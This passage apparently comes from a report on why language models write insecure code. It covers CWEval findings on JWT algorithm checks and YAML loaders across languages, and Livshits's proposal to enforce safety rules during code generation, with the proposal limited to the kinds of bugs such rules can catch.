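Library authors can sometimes keep every model from making a particular mistake. Many websites use signed tokens to remember who has logged in. The token's header names the algorithm that produced the signature, but the sender can put anything there, so a well-written program accepts only an algorithm its developer chose in advance.

Santos de Moura and colleagues included this check in CWEval's results for several languages. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working Go programs failed it, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The usual Python library stops with an error unless the programmer names an algorithm, so the code has to look something like this:

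```python
claims = jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

In Go, a shorter version works without naming one:

```go
token, err := jwt.Parse(raw, func(t *jwt.Token) (any, error) {
    return key, nil
})
```

The insecure programs that the researchers inspected verified the signature but accepted any algorithm in the HMAC family. An attacker without the key couldn't forge a token with any of these algorithms, so the 73% doesn't mean that strangers could log in to most of these programs. It is better evidence of how models respond to a library's design, because the same models almost always named the algorithm when the library required it.

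In another comparison, which involved reading YAML, a common format for settings files, 80% of the working Python programs were vulnerable and none of the JavaScript ones were. The JavaScript library is safe by default, but the Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, which can run code hidden in the file. Most models used it, though about one Python program in five called the safe loader instead.

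Most models wrote insecure code most often in C. To display a user's name safely on a web page, a C programmer has to write the escaping function, while Python and Go need only one call to an existing function. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models take the shortest path that the language or prompt offers. They propose putting safe functions into the prompt but didn't test this. Written guidance sharply reduced GPT-5.5's mistakes with Java cryptography, which suggests that their proposal would help.

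A general library can't supply the rule for who may read record 1042. But the clinic's developer could write one function that fetches only the records the logged-in user may read, and remove every other way to reach the table. An agent that later adds a print view would then have a safe function to call, and would have to create another way to reach the table to avoid using it.

### Ruling out unsafe code as it is written

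The Python token library makes one dangerous omission impossible. In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) argues for a similar approach across the whole process of writing code. He criticises what he calls "fighting fire with fire", in which one model writes a program and others search it for flaws.

His main reason is that serious flaws often appear only under rare combinations of conditions. A defender has a limited budget and has to avoid damaging the running system, while an attacker can spend months on one target. The attacker may also have a better model. A clinic's site could stay online for a decade, and attackers using next year's models may break code that withstands today's.

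Formal proof offers stronger guarantees, but Livshits doubts that it suits people who build software by chatting with a model. One system he discusses, Astrogator, verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones. People have to confirm its formal description of what they want and deal with the cases it can't settle, so a clinic manager who accepts every change without reading it would be the weakest part of such a system.

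Livshits would instead apply fixed rules while the model writes, so that it can't produce certain unsafe code. The rules might insert a bounds check before every array access, or escape all text before it reaches a web page. This is difficult for most language models because they write from beginning to end. If the first half of a program hasn't made the user's input safe, the second half still might, so a rule applied too early would block good code.

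He therefore favours diffusion models, which draft the whole program and then refine it, so the rules can apply to the complete structure. He also points out that most security repairs change only one or two lines, which suggests that many rules could work on small pieces of code.

The paper makes an argument but doesn't test such a system. Its criticism of automated attackers is sound if the goal is a guarantee, but FALCON's results show that these attackers can still prevent many flaws. The proposed rules suit implementation bugs much better than design flaws. For example, every program should escape text before displaying it, but whether it should hide one user's records from another depends on the program.

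Fixing the clinic's record page takes one extra condition, which fits Livshits's point about small changes. A generator could rule out any query on the records table that lacks this condition. But somebody would first have to specify that patients may see only their own records, and that their doctors need access too.
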